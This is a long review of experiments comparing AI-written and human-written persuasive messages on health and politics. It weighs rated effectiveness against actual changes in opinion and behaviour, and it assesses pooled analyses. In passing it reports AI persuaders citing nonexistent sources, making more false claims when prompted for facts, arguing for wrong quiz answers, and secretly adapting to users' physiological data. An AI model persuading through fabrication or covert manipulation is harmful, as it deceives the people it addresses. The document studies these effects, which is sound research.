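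Structure is a better explanation for the fact-checking result. Readers said that the LLM articles began with the main point and left out unnecessary detail, while some of the human ones seemed scattered or angry. They also found the LLM articles easier to follow, even though those articles scored as harder on standard readability formulas, which use measures such as sentence length. Readers took references to reputable sources as a sign of professionalism, but Zhou and colleagues note that the models' citations were sometimes wrong or nonexistent.

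*Evaluating AI-Mediated Health Communication via Large Language Model–Based Frequently Asked Questions Rewriting* (Chuan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether clearer and more positive writing changes minds. The researchers took 11 common questions about clinical trials from the websites of hospitals and health organisations. Half of the 440 US participants read the original answers. The other half read answers rewritten by GPT-4o, which the researchers had asked to be brief and empathetic and to encourage readers to take part in trials. The rewritten answers were at about a seventh-grade reading level instead of an eleventh-grade one, and their tone was much more positive.

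Chuan and colleagues asked people about taking part in trials before and after they read either GPT-4o's answers or the original pages, rather than asking them to rate the text. Changes on five measures of attitudes, social norms and confidence did not differ significantly between the two groups. The measure that came closest was people's judgement of whether taking part is good or harmful, which rose by 0.26 points on a seven-point scale with GPT-4o's answers and 0.13 with the original pages, a difference just short of significance. The share who moved from "no" or "don't know" to "yes" on taking part was 16% with GPT-4o and 18% with the original pages.

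Chuan and colleagues then looked for groups in which GPT-4o had done better, and they report in their abstract that attitudes improved among older adults, Black participants and people with particular fears about treatment. Testing many groups risks false positives, as testing the 17 HPV themes did. The finding for people aged 65 and over rests on 21 participants, 14 of whom read GPT-4o's answers and seven the originals. For race, the overall test for a difference in effect between racial groups was not significant. A new trial would need to test whether these improvements are real.

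*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* (Chang, Cai and Zhao, 2025) found a similar gap between ratings and intentions. The 480 smokers in the study rated ChatGPT's anti-smoking texts as more effective than an essay about the tobacco plant, but the texts did not significantly strengthen their intention to quit. The study had no human-written campaign text for comparison, so it does not show whether a person would have written better ones.

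### Warmth

LLMs tend to write warmly. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026) found in a pooled analysis that AI replies received empathy ratings about one standard deviation higher than physicians' replies did. According to *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (2025), chatbot replies contained more validation and more praise for seeking help than physicians' replies, and sounded less hurried.

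Huang, Berry and colleagues (2025) came close to testing the effect of warmth directly in *Comparing Large Language Model AI and Human-Generated Coaching Messages*. An experienced weight-loss coach and GPT-3.5 each wrote five messages based on the same records of weight, calories and exercise. Adults in a weight-loss trial rated how helpful the messages were, from 1 to 5. The first readers found the AI's messages negative and impersonal. The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 for a "very encouraging and empathetic message with touches of humor" and some format changes, and showed the results to new readers alongside the coach's original messages.

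| | First prompt | Warmer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 47 | 40 |
| AI ratings of 3 or higher | 66% | 82% |
| Coach ratings of 3 or higher | 89% | 88% |
| Coach's lead ($d$) | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| AI messages mistaken for human ones | 30% | 50% |

The warmer prompt raised the AI's ratings by about half a standard deviation. The new readers scored the coach's messages about the same as the first group had, which suggests that the AI's ratings rose because of the new prompt rather than the new readers. However, some participants complained of "cheerleading" or found the enthusiasm patronising. Nobody measured whether the warmer messages helped people lose weight.

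According to the abstract, the AI messages "matched" the coach's after the change, but the coach's remaining lead was still statistically significant. That test treated each reader's five pairs of ratings as if they came from five different people, which makes a result look more certain than it is, so it is unclear whether the coach kept a small lead. The researchers also helped the AI somewhat by picking some of its messages from several attempts.

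### Local language and accuracy in Kenya and Nigeria

Warm or familiar language can also hide mistakes. *AI-Driven Health Messaging and Epistemic Justice in the Global South* (Addie and McNealy, 2025) compared 80 messages from health ministries and local organisations with 40 from ChatGPT and S.A.R.A.H., a World Health Organization chatbot. The messages were about vaccines and maternal health in Kenya and Nigeria. The AI messages used local metaphors and references more often than the researchers expected, but they often lacked depth and contained language errors. The traditional messages were more accurate but made little use of community knowledge.

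Gavi's *Vaccines and motherhood* describes an AI-written post for young Kenyans that answered fears about fertility with the slogan "YOUNG, LIT, AND VAXXED!" The research team concluded that neither approach was superior, but based this on its own reading of the messages, not on ratings from the public. Young Kenyans might have liked the slogan more or less than the researchers did.

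## Whether ratings predict changed minds and changed behaviour

*I understand your perspective* (2026) notes that much of the research on LLM persuasion measures how persuasive people find the models' messages. These ratings predict changed minds only if higher-rated messages usually change minds more.

Researchers can test whether ratings predict persuasion by using pairs of messages and randomly assigning each reader one message from a pair. Readers rate the message and then report an opinion, an intention or something they did. The ratings are correct for a pair if the higher-rated message also has the larger effect. Ratings unrelated to persuasion would still be correct for about half of the pairs.

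### How often the higher-rated message works better

Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher, collected 151 such comparisons in a 2018 review. The higher-rated message was also more effective in 58% of them, which O'Keefe reported as not significantly better than chance. O'Keefe also ranked the messages within each of 35 studies by rating and by effect. The average correlation between the two rankings was −0.05, or practically none.

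If the 151 comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 58% figure would run from about 50% to 66%. Many of them probably came from the same studies, which would make the interval wider. So the ratings may be no better than chance, or they may be right about two times in three.

There is also a reason to think that 58% is too low. Messages on the same subject tend to differ little in their effects. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that writers face, such as whether to tell a story, and found small average differences in persuasiveness. When the true difference is small, a study can easily get the order of the effects wrong by chance, and correct ratings then count as a mistake. Suppose the ratings identify the truly better message with probability $r$, and the study's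 measure of effect does so with probability $q$. If their errors are independent, they agree with probability

$$rq + (1-r)(1-q).$$

If the true difference is 0.1 standard deviations and each message has 100 readers, $q$ is about 0.76. Agreement of 58% then means that $r$ is about 0.65.

But the errors may not be independent, because the same readers often supply both measures. A group that happens to include more people keen on vaccination will tend to give higher ratings and report stronger intentions. This makes the two measures agree more often than they should, so 58% could also be too high.

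### What a rating advantage is worth to a campaign

Suppose a campaign must choose between an official text message and an AI-written one, and knows only that readers rated the AI's message higher. One message would lead to 200 extra vaccinations per 10,000 recipients and the other to 100, but the campaign doesn't know which is which.

Tossing a coin would bring 150 extra vaccinations on average. Choosing the higher-rated message would bring

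$$0.58 \times 200 + 0.42 \times 100 = 158.$$

A perfect choice of message would bring 200 vaccinations, 50 more than choosing without the ratings. Using the ratings would add 8 of those 50, or between 0 and 16 across the confidence interval.

Other evidence can easily outweigh an advantage of this size. Suppose the official message did well in an earlier trial, and the campaign therefore thought it 70% likely to be the better one. The AI message starts with a 30% chance, and its higher rating changes the odds to

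$$\frac{0.30}{0.70} \times \frac{0.58}{0.42} \approx 0.59,$$

which is a probability of 37%. The campaign should still send the official message.

O'Keefe's rate doesn't distinguish small rating gaps from large ones. A larger gap is presumably better evidence, but the rate doesn't show how much better. GPT-3's lead over the CDC in perceived effectiveness was small, about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations.

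### The defence of ratings

Several researchers replied to O'Keefe. Joseph Cappella argued that perceived effectiveness is a reliable, valid and efficient measure of persuasiveness. In *Evidence of the real-world effectiveness of public health media campaigns*, Davis and Duke (2018) argued that the success of real campaigns supports the use of ratings in planning them. Campaign planners commonly use ratings to develop adverts, including those for The Real Cost, the FDA's campaign against smoking and vaping among young people. But a campaign's success doesn't show that the rejected adverts would have done worse.

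Many of the numbers that support using ratings are correlations across people, meaning that those who rate a message higher also tend to hold the opinion it promotes. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* reports an average correlation of 0.41 between ratings and attitudes across 40 sets of results, after correcting for imprecise measurement. In a pooled analysis of six studies that followed people over time, ratings of anti-smoking messages had a correlation of 0.26 with intentions to quit and 0.20 with quitting behaviour.

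O'Keefe objects that these correlations show which people are likely to act, while campaigners need to know which message will work better. The invented figures below, for six readers, show how ratings can predict who will act without predicting which message will work better.

| | Readers' ratings (1 to 5) | Average rating | The same readers' intentions (0 to 100) | Average intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
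| Message A | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 30, 50, 70 | 50 |
| Message B | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 35, 55, 75 | 55 |

Among the readers of each message, those who gave it higher ratings also had stronger intentions. Across all six readers, the correlation between ratings and intentions is 0.76, well above the average correlation of 0.41 between ratings and attitudes. Yet message A has the higher average rating and the lower average intention.

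Such a correlation could arise because people who already agree with a message find it more convincing. Non-smokers, for example, often rate anti-smoking messages higher than smokers do. In the GPT-3 study, vaccinated readers rated both the CDC's messages and GPT-3's around a point higher than unvaccinated readers did. If people who were about to quit smoking anyway give anti-smoking adverts high ratings, the ratings will predict quitting even if the adverts have no effect.

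Something similar may have happened in *Effects of Vaping Prevention Messages on Electronic Vapor Product Beliefs*, a trial with 569 young adults in Vermont. Some saw eight messages about vaping and the others saw eight about sun safety. People responded well to the vaping messages, but the messages had no detectable effect on their beliefs about vaping, how harmful they thought it was or whether they vaped. Even so, people who rated the vaping messages higher were less likely to say a month later that they intended to try cigarettes.

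Defenders of ratings have also tried to show that ratings come before persuasion. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* found that data from two surveys about fear-based messages fitted better with ratings influencing persuasion than with the reverse. People's earlier views could still have influenced both.

*Efficiently and Effectively Evaluating Public Service Announcements* (2013), which Cappella co-wrote, came closer to the question by averaging ratings for each message. 1,139 smokers each watched four anti-smoking adverts picked at random from 100. But they reported their intentions to quit only after watching all four, so O'Keefe argues that the study cannot compare the effects of individual adverts.

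Experiments that compared two sets of videos provide better evidence for those who defend ratings. Noar, Rohde and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Actual and Perceived Effectiveness of E-Cigarette Prevention Advertisements among Adolescents*, showed 543 US teenagers either two Real Cost adverts or two Mayo Clinic videos about the harms of vaping. The Real Cost adverts got higher ratings, and the teenagers who saw them had more negative attitudes to vaping and weaker intentions to vape. In *Examining the Longitudinal Relationship between Perceived and Actual Message Effectiveness*, which followed 1,514 adolescents for three weeks, Real Cost adverts again got higher ratings than control videos at the first visit, and the adolescents who saw them were less susceptible to vaping at the last visit.

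*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* cites the three-week trial as evidence against the critics. The trial is evidence that the ratings correctly predicted the result of one comparison, which needs to be weighed alongside O'Keefe's 151 comparisons. The comparison in the earlier experiment was also easy. Noar and colleagues expected the Mayo Clinic videos to do worse because they were informational clips for a general audience, while the FDA had developed its adverts with teenagers. A health agency deciding between a good AI draft and a good official message has a harder choice.

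### Judging a message and judging its effect on oneself

Defenders also argue that some rating questions predict effects better than others. *Incremental criterion validity of message perceptions and effects perceptions* (Baig, Noar and colleagues, 2021) compared people's judgements of a message's text, called message perceptions ("This message is convincing"), with their judgements of its effect on them, called effects perceptions ("This message discourages me from wanting to smoke").

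In a study by Baig and colleagues, 703 smokers carried cigarette packs for three weeks with labels about either the chemicals in smoke or the disposal of litter. They rated the messages themselves (message perceptions) and the messages' effect on them (effects perceptions), and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.82. In a statistical model that included both, message perceptions were linked to how much attention people paid to the labels, while effects perceptions were linked to quitting behaviours, such as stubbing out a cigarette early. But the smokers gave their ratings and reported their behaviour at the same final visit, so someone who had been cutting down for other reasons might have credited the label.

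The vaping experiment with teenagers had similar results. Effects perceptions, together with background characteristics such as age and past vaping, accounted for 46% of the variation in intentions to vape, compared with 37% for message perceptions and the same characteristics. In a model with both kinds of rating, higher effects perceptions went with weaker intentions to vape. But among teenagers who felt equally put off vaping, those who thought more highly of the adverts as adverts tended to have slightly stronger intentions to vape.

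These are also correlations across people, so O'Keefe's objection applies. But if the defenders are right, their distinction weakens much of the evidence on AI. Karinshak and colleagues' scale of perceived effectiveness consists mainly of message perceptions, and the ratings of clarity and quality in the folic acid and road-safety studies are also judgements of the text.

Some researchers also ask readers to predict a message's effect on other people. *The doctor knows or the evidence shows*, an experiment on COVID-19 vaccine messages for parents, used items such as "This quote will be effective in encouraging parents to get their children vaccinated". The paper describes perceived effectiveness as a validated "strong predictor" of intention and behaviour, a much stronger claim than O'Keefe's review supports.

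### Checks with AI persuaders

Hayes and Meader (2026), in *Leading and Misleading*, gave AI and human authors the same prompt. The AI did better on every measure, but its lead was smaller for changes in attitudes and behaviour than for message quality. Hayes and Meader conclude that message quality is not an effective measure of persuasion. Their result supports a narrower conclusion, that judging by quality would have correctly identified the AI as more persuasive but overstated its lead.

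People may also disagree about which text is more persuasive. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), crowdsourced judges compared 22 debaters in pairs. Their agreement was only 0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The overall ranking was still stable, because individual differences tend to cancel out in an average. A stable ranking reliably shows which debaters people find more persuasive, but those debaters may not change the most minds.

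*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that ratings of persuasiveness can change without a matching change in how far opinions move. A GPT-4 Turbo chatbot argued against the opinions of 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets. In half of the conversations, it secretly received data on the person's heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to adapt to them. Before people knew about this, they rated the adapting version 1.42 points more persuasive than the other version on a seven-point scale. After the researchers told them about the sensors, ratings fell and the adapting version's lead shrank to 0.33 points, no longer a significant difference. But opinions moved towards the chatbot's position about as much as before.

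This suggests that people can think less of a persuader without becoming harder to persuade. With only 24 people, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate drop in persuasion. The researchers also told everyone about the sensors halfway through, so ratings may have fallen simply because people had grown tired of arguing with a chatbot.

### From intention to vaccination

Measuring intentions avoids some of the problems with ratings, but in Webb and Sheeran's pooled experiments, behaviour changed only a little over half as much as intention did. Three field trials of COVID-19 booster reminders show how much smaller the effect on actual vaccinations can be.

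Silvia Saccardo, Hengchen Dai and colleagues ran the trials in autumn 2022 with UCLA Health, a large Californian healthcare system. The analysis covered 314,824 patients who had completed their original course of COVID-19 vaccination. Each patient was randomly assigned to receive one of 14 text messages or no text. According to vaccination records, 12.4% of those who received no text got the new booster within four weeks. The texts raised this by 1.1 percentage points on average.

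The trials differed in why the researchers expected their messages to work. The table compares each kind of addition with a simpler reminder.

| Addition to the reminder | Evidence beforehand | Difference in vaccination (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Telling patients to "claim your dose" | Raised vaccination in an earlier field trial | +0.79 |
| Facts about the booster, praise for completing the original course, or both | Raised ratings and intentions online | −0.12 to +0.30 in three comparisons |
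| Suggesting a flu shot at the same visit | Favoured by experts and the public | −0.25 |

Only the "claim your dose" difference was statistically significant, and it comes from an exploratory comparison across the three trials. In a comparison planned in advance, adding that phrase and a booking link to a text about doctors' recommendations had no detectable effect.

In an earlier online experiment, 1,774 adults eligible for the booster rated the messages with facts or praise 0.3 to 0.9 points more persuasive than a simple reminder, on a seven-point scale. Their intentions to get the booster were also about 0.4 points higher with these messages. Among patients, the same approaches had no detectable advantage over the simple reminder.

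In *Ownership Language in Text Reminders Yields Action* (Kish), Saccardo says that the messages backed by online studies or experts "did not work in the field". That is slightly too strong, because the results don't rule out a benefit. The factual messages had the best result of the three comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.9 points (calculated from the published test statistics). A gain of 0.9 points would be nearly as large as the average effect of sending a reminder at all.

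Even so, the result is well below what the online experiment suggests. The published statistics imply a standard deviation of about 2 points for intentions, so the rise of 0.4 points is an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations. At Webb and Sheeran's average rate, that would change behaviour by about 0.11 standard deviations. Starting from a vaccination rate of around 13%, about 2.5 more people per 100 would get vaccinated, nearly three times the upper limit for the factual messages.

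Forecasts did no better in the flu-shot trial. The researchers asked 40 people at behavioural science conferences and 498 members of the public to pick the most effective of its three messages. Sixty per cent of the experts and 70% of the public chose the text that encouraged patients to get the booster and a flu shot at the same time. That was the only one of the 14 texts that did not significantly raise vaccination compared with no text. Ratings also favoured the flu-shot messages, by 0.43 points out of seven. Intentions were a better guide, as they were only 0.1 points higher than with the simple reminder, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

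Other research suggests that intentions are usually a good guide to which of two messages will change behaviour more. O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, examined 317 studies of 22 message variations and found that messages' relative effectiveness was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour, with intentions an especially good guide to behaviour. Part of this similarity may be because the messages differed little on any outcome. But O'Keefe compared outcomes within the same study, whereas the booster researchers measured intentions in paid survey participants and vaccination in patients who got a text. Survey participants had to read the message to answer questions about it, but patients could ignore it, or agree with it and never book an appointment.

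## Experiments that measured changes of opinion, and the pooled results

Experiments that measure opinions can include a control group, which shows how much each message changed its readers' opinions. Most of these experiments are about politics. In those that used fixed texts, AI messages changed opinions about as much as messages written by ordinary people. In live conversation, the newest models have changed opinions more than expert human persuaders have.

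### Policy messages by GPT-3 and lay writers

The smoking-ban experiment was one of three that Bai and colleagues ran with a total of 4,829 US adults in November and December 2022. The second used the same design for a ban on assault weapons, a much more divisive policy. The third compared AI messages with a control group only, on a carbon tax, a child tax credit, paid parental leave and automatic voter registration. The table shows how much more support rose among people who read the messages than in the control group, in points on a 0–100 scale, with 95% confidence intervals.

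| | Smoking ban | Assault weapons ban | Four other policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Participants | 1,203 | 2,016 | 1,610 |
| AI messages, unselected | 3.6 (1.9 to 5.3) | 1.8 (0.7 to 2.9) | 3.2 (2.3 to 4.0) |
| AI messages that people selected | 5.0 (3.3 to 6.8) | 2.4 (1.2 to 3.5) | not tested |
| Lay writers' messages | 3.4 (1.7 to 5.1) | 2.4 (1.2 to 3.5) | not tested |

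Unselected AI messages did slightly better than lay writers' messages on smoking and slightly worse on guns, and chance could explain both differences. In the two experiments combined, the AI messages' effect was 0.3 points smaller, with an interval from 1.3 points smaller to 0.7 points larger (calculated from the published results). The lay writers' messages had an effect of only about 2.7 points, so the AI messages could have been anywhere from half as effective to about a quarter more effective. However, each side had 50 messages per policy, so a few unusually good or bad ones affect the results much less than in the GPT-3 vaccine study, which had ten.

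Having people select the AI messages added an estimated 0.9 points across the two experiments, just short of statistical significance.

Readers rated the supposed writers of the AI messages as better informed, more logical and less angry than the lay writers, although about 94% of readers believed that a person had written the AI text. The AI messages did not change opinions more than the lay messages did, despite these better impressions and their greater average length (237 words against 200).

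Judgements of persuasiveness can favour AI far more strongly than this. *I understand your perspective* used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Crowdworkers compared human replies that had changed the poster's mind with replies by GPT-3.5 and two small open models. In 83% of cases, they thought the AI's reply was more likely to succeed. But the posters never saw the AI replies, so nobody knows whether those would have changed their minds.

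### Propaganda articles and health stories

Goldstein and colleagues ran their propaganda experiment in December 2021. It is the only experiment here in which the human-written texts did detectably better. They gave GPT-3 three propaganda articles on other subjects as models of style, plus a sentence or two from the original article that stated its main point. Each participant read articles on two of the six topics and answered questions about the other four without reading anything. The answers on those four topics served as the control.

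Reading an article raised agreement by around 20 percentage points, compared with 2 to 4 points on the scale for policy messages. The first figure is a change in the share of people who agreed, and the second is a change in the average answer. The questions also differed. One article stated that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. Few Americans are likely to have had a firm view on that, whereas most already have some opinion about guns or smoking.

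The propagandists' articles were also a fairly low standard to match, because they contained typing errors and bad grammar. When the researchers corrected the sample articles and gave GPT-3 a plain statement of the claim, 46.4% of its readers agreed with the claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the originals. That difference could easily be due to chance. Readers found GPT-3's articles at least as trustworthy and well written as the originals.

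*Can AI tell good stories?* (Chu and Liu, 2024) used three experiments to compare stories by GPT-4 with human-written ones from social science research and real interventions. The AI stories were often as persuasive as the human ones. Readers of the AI stories came up with fewer objections in two experiments and about as many in the third. They were as absorbed as readers of the human stories in two experiments and less absorbed in the other. In the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI*, Chu said that AI is consistent and coherent but "still weaker at writing engaging stories than people are".

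Two of these experiments, with 348 and 386 people, measured support for a policy and intentions to act. Experiments of that size could easily miss a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which is about the size of GPT-3's lead over the CDC in the repeat of the vaccine study. Messages reported as having "matched" could therefore still differ by an amount that a health agency might care about.

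### Debates and a quiz for money

In a conversation, a persuader can answer objections as they come up. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes 600 online debates of about ten minutes with 900 people. Each person argued a randomly chosen side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against either GPT-4 or another participant. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

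The odds of ending up closer to the opponent's view were 22% higher with GPT-4 than with a human opponent, but the interval ran from 16% lower to 77% higher. When GPT-4 also had facts about the person, such as age and politics, the odds were 81% higher (26% to 161%). This second result means that, leaving out ties, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64% of comparisons:

$$\frac{1.812}{1 + 1.812} = 0.644.$$

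Without the facts, the same calculation gives 55%.

The original article said that GPT-4 did significantly better with the facts than without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that statement in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The corrected difference falls just short of statistical significance, so the debates do not establish that the facts helped.

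Debating made persuasion harder. People tended to finish more convinced of the side they had argued, except when they faced GPT-4 and it had personal facts about them. The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it wrote less than its human opponents. Later experiments suggest that this brevity was a serious handicap.

In the main experiment of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. The others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, or a person who was paid whenever the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

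Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer a human persuader argued for 59.9% of the time. Persuaders argued for right and wrong answers equally often, so quiz takers who ignored them would still have chosen the persuader's answer about half the time. Measured from 50%, Claude's effect was 17.5 points, about 1.8 times the human persuaders' 9.9. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 45.7% of the time if the persuader was Claude and 35.4% of the time if it was a person.

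Claude's influence faded over the course of the quiz, while the human persuaders' did not. This decline matters for a health service that contacts the same people repeatedly. But changes in quiz answers are a weak guide to changes in opinion about vaccines, because a quiz taker who doesn't know the answer has little reason to reject a confident suggestion.

### What a conversation adds

The best comparison of a single message with a conversation is in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 UK adults took part in its experiments, which covered 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Some participants read a 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, while others had a conversation with the same model. The experiments did not include human persuaders.

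Conversations with GPT-4o changed opinions by 2.9 points (41%) more than a single message it wrote did. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points (52%). These figures imply that a message moved opinions by about 7 points, roughly two-thirds as much as a conversation. A 200-word message takes about a minute to read, while the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. An organisation that can send a message to a million people but get only a few of them to chat may therefore change more opinions with the message.

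Comparing the 7 points with the 2 to 4 points for GPT-3's messages does not measure progress, because the countries, issues and participants were different. It also does not isolate the effect of conversation, because a chatbot that replies seven times can present far more material than a 200-word message. A longer written text might have closed some of the gap.

The amount of material seems to matter. The researchers gave the models one of eight persuasion strategies, chosen at random. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Techniques from psychology, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, were less persuasive. Strategies that led a model to make more checkable claims also tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points per additional claim.

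The extra claims were often less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. The false claims themselves do not seem to have increased persuasion. In a separate test, telling an open model to make up information increased its false claims but did not make it significantly more persuasive.

Between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues did not report a comparable figure for single messages, so it is unclear whether conversation also makes the change of opinion last longer.

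### Current models against experts

Hackenburg and colleagues tested this explanation directly in their trials against debaters and canvassers, which ran between October 2025 and May 2026. Their models included Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy questions, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, while the AI moved them by about 13.

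Forty-three of the debaters then returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI, saw which of their own conversations had worked and could look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more checkable claims per conversation, but were not significantly more persuasive. The AI still led by 4.1 points.

Slowing the AI down removed its lead. The researchers made some of the models reply at the debaters' pace, sending about 55 words after a minute and a half instead of 294 words almost at once. Against the coached debaters, the slowed AI's lead was 0.0 points, with an interval from 1.7 behind to 1.6 ahead. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37.

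To keep out AI-generated text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting and prevented the human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. Somebody writing a leaflet doesn't face these restrictions, has days to gather facts, and can include as many as fit. Much of the AI's advantage in conversation should therefore disappear when both sides write a text of the same length.

The AI's advantage may not disappear entirely in single messages. Even at human speed, the AI did about as well as coached champions, who moved opinions by 9.7 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary panel members. A current model could still write more persuasive short messages than most people, even if it did no better than an expert. This is a guess, because none of these trials tested single messages.

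A final trial measured behaviour by letting people give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional fundraisers. Compared with a control group, they gave 21 pence more after talking to Claude and 7 pence more after talking to a fundraiser. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect.

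Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with campaign videos. In August 2025 they tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 in the United States. Talking to a chatbot raised the share of people who supported lower, in-state college fees for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, while watching a 30- to 60-second video raised it by 13.5 points.

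On the minimum wage, the chatbots shifted opinions by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for the video. However, the video had failed to play, so the researchers estimated its effect from an earlier trial. In November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4 shifted opinions on the same two issues by 12 to 19 points, but there was no human comparison.

These results show that a campaign might persuade people better with a chatbot than with a video, if they were willing to talk to it. They do not show that AI makes better arguments, because the chatbot and the video differed in length and format as well as in the source of the arguments. People chatting with an AI saw a median of 614 words from it and could reply.

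Chen and colleagues also cast doubt on how widely the advice to use facts applies, since they used the same instruction as the UK experiments and found no benefit overall. The instruction seemed to help Claude and Grok slightly, but GPT-5 shifted opinions by 11 points with it and 20 without it. Using more facts may generally persuade people, but telling a particular model to do so can apparently make it do less of something else that works.

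### What the pooled average covers

In an analysis published in December 2025, Hölbling and colleagues searched for studies up to 22 May 2025 and found seven that met their criteria, with 17,422 participants in total. Across 12 comparisons, the average difference between LLMs and people was $g = 0.02$ in the LLMs' favour (95% confidence interval −0.048 to 0.093). An average lead of even 0.1 standard deviations for either side is therefore unlikely.

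Some of the 12 results favour AI and others favour people. About 76% of the variation between them reflects real differences between the comparisons rather than chance, so the average of $g = 0.02$ does not mean that AI and people will perform equally in any particular setting.

The analysis combines opinions with ratings and quiz answers, and it compares AI with quite different alternatives. Nearly half of the participants come from an earlier trial by Chen's team, which compared an older Claude model with campaign videos. Because the search ended in May 2025, the analysis includes none of the trials with expert persuaders. It is a fair summary of the evidence on models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, which are now out of date.

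### Why the combined model is fragile

Hölbling and colleagues then tested whether the AI model, the format (single message or conversation) or the subject explained the differences between studies. Tested one at a time, none had a statistically significant effect. A statistical model with all three explained 82% of the variation between studies. Its results also suggested that LLMs do much better compared with human persuaders in conversations than in single messages, and that GPT-3 persuades better than GPT-4.

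They warn that this model may be fitting chance patterns, since it has five predictors for only 12 results. This risk is greater because results from the same study always share the same AI family, format and subject, so the 12 results cover only seven different combinations. The last column below gives the model's value of $g$ for each combination, calculated from its published coefficients.

| Study | AI family | Format | Subject | Results | Participants | Fitted $g$ |
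|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Claude 3 | Conversation | Other | 1 | 708 | −0.07 |
| Chen's earlier trial | Claude 3 | Conversation | Politics | 2 | 8,411 | −0.02 |
| Salvi and colleagues | GPT-4 | Conversation | Politics | 2 | 600 | 0.22 |
| Chu and Liu | GPT-4 | Single message | Health | 2 | 734 | −0.05 |
| Goldstein and colleagues | GPT-3 | Single message | Other | 1 | 4,116 | −0.10 |
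| Karinshak and colleagues | GPT-3 | Single message | Health | 2 | 1,245 | 0.17 |
| Bai and colleagues | GPT-3 | Single message | Politics | 2 | 1,608 | −0.05 |

With five predictors and a starting value, the model has six adjustable numbers to fit seven combinations. A seventh would let it match every study's average exactly, so even with six it would explain most of the variation between studies, almost regardless of the true causes.

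GPT-3's estimated advantage of 0.22 over GPT-4 comes from single messages about health, the only combination of format and topic that both model families share. It is the difference between 0.17 for Karinshak and colleagues and −0.05 for Chu and Liu. But the 0.17 comes from readers' ratings of selected vaccine messages, while Chu and Liu measured opinions and intentions. The gap may reflect that difference in measurement and have nothing to do with the AI models.

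The estimated advantage of conversation, 0.49, has a similar weakness. GPT-4 is the only family with results in both formats, but its conversations were about politics and its single messages were about health. To allow for this, the model adds the gap between health and politics in the GPT-3 studies, which again compares ratings with opinions:

$$\underbrace{0.22}_{\text{GPT-4 debates}} + \underbrace{(0.17 + 0.05)}_{\text{health minus politics, GPT-3}} - \underbrace{(-0.05)}_{\text{GPT-4 stories}} = 0.49.$$

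The first two terms add up to a prediction of 0.44 for a conversation with GPT-4 about health, but none of the seven studies tested that combination. One of the two results behind the figure for GPT-4 debates comes from debates in which GPT-4 had personal facts about its opponent.

The model's fitted value for the quiz study is −0.07, which slightly favors human persuaders, but quiz takers followed Claude clearly more often than they followed people. Either the model fits this study poorly or the analysis entered its result in a way that does not match the published percentages.

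The UK experiments are much better evidence about format, because they randomly assigned people to read a message from an AI or have a conversation with the same AI. They show that AI persuades more in conversation than in a message, but the same may be true of human persuaders. To find out whether the AI's lead over humans grows in conversation, researchers would need to test the same AI and the same human persuaders in both formats.

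### An earlier analysis of AI communicators

Huang and Wang (2023), in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, combined far more evidence, from 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 people. They too found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. AI was less effective than people at changing intentions, but about as effective at changing perceptions, attitudes and behaviour.

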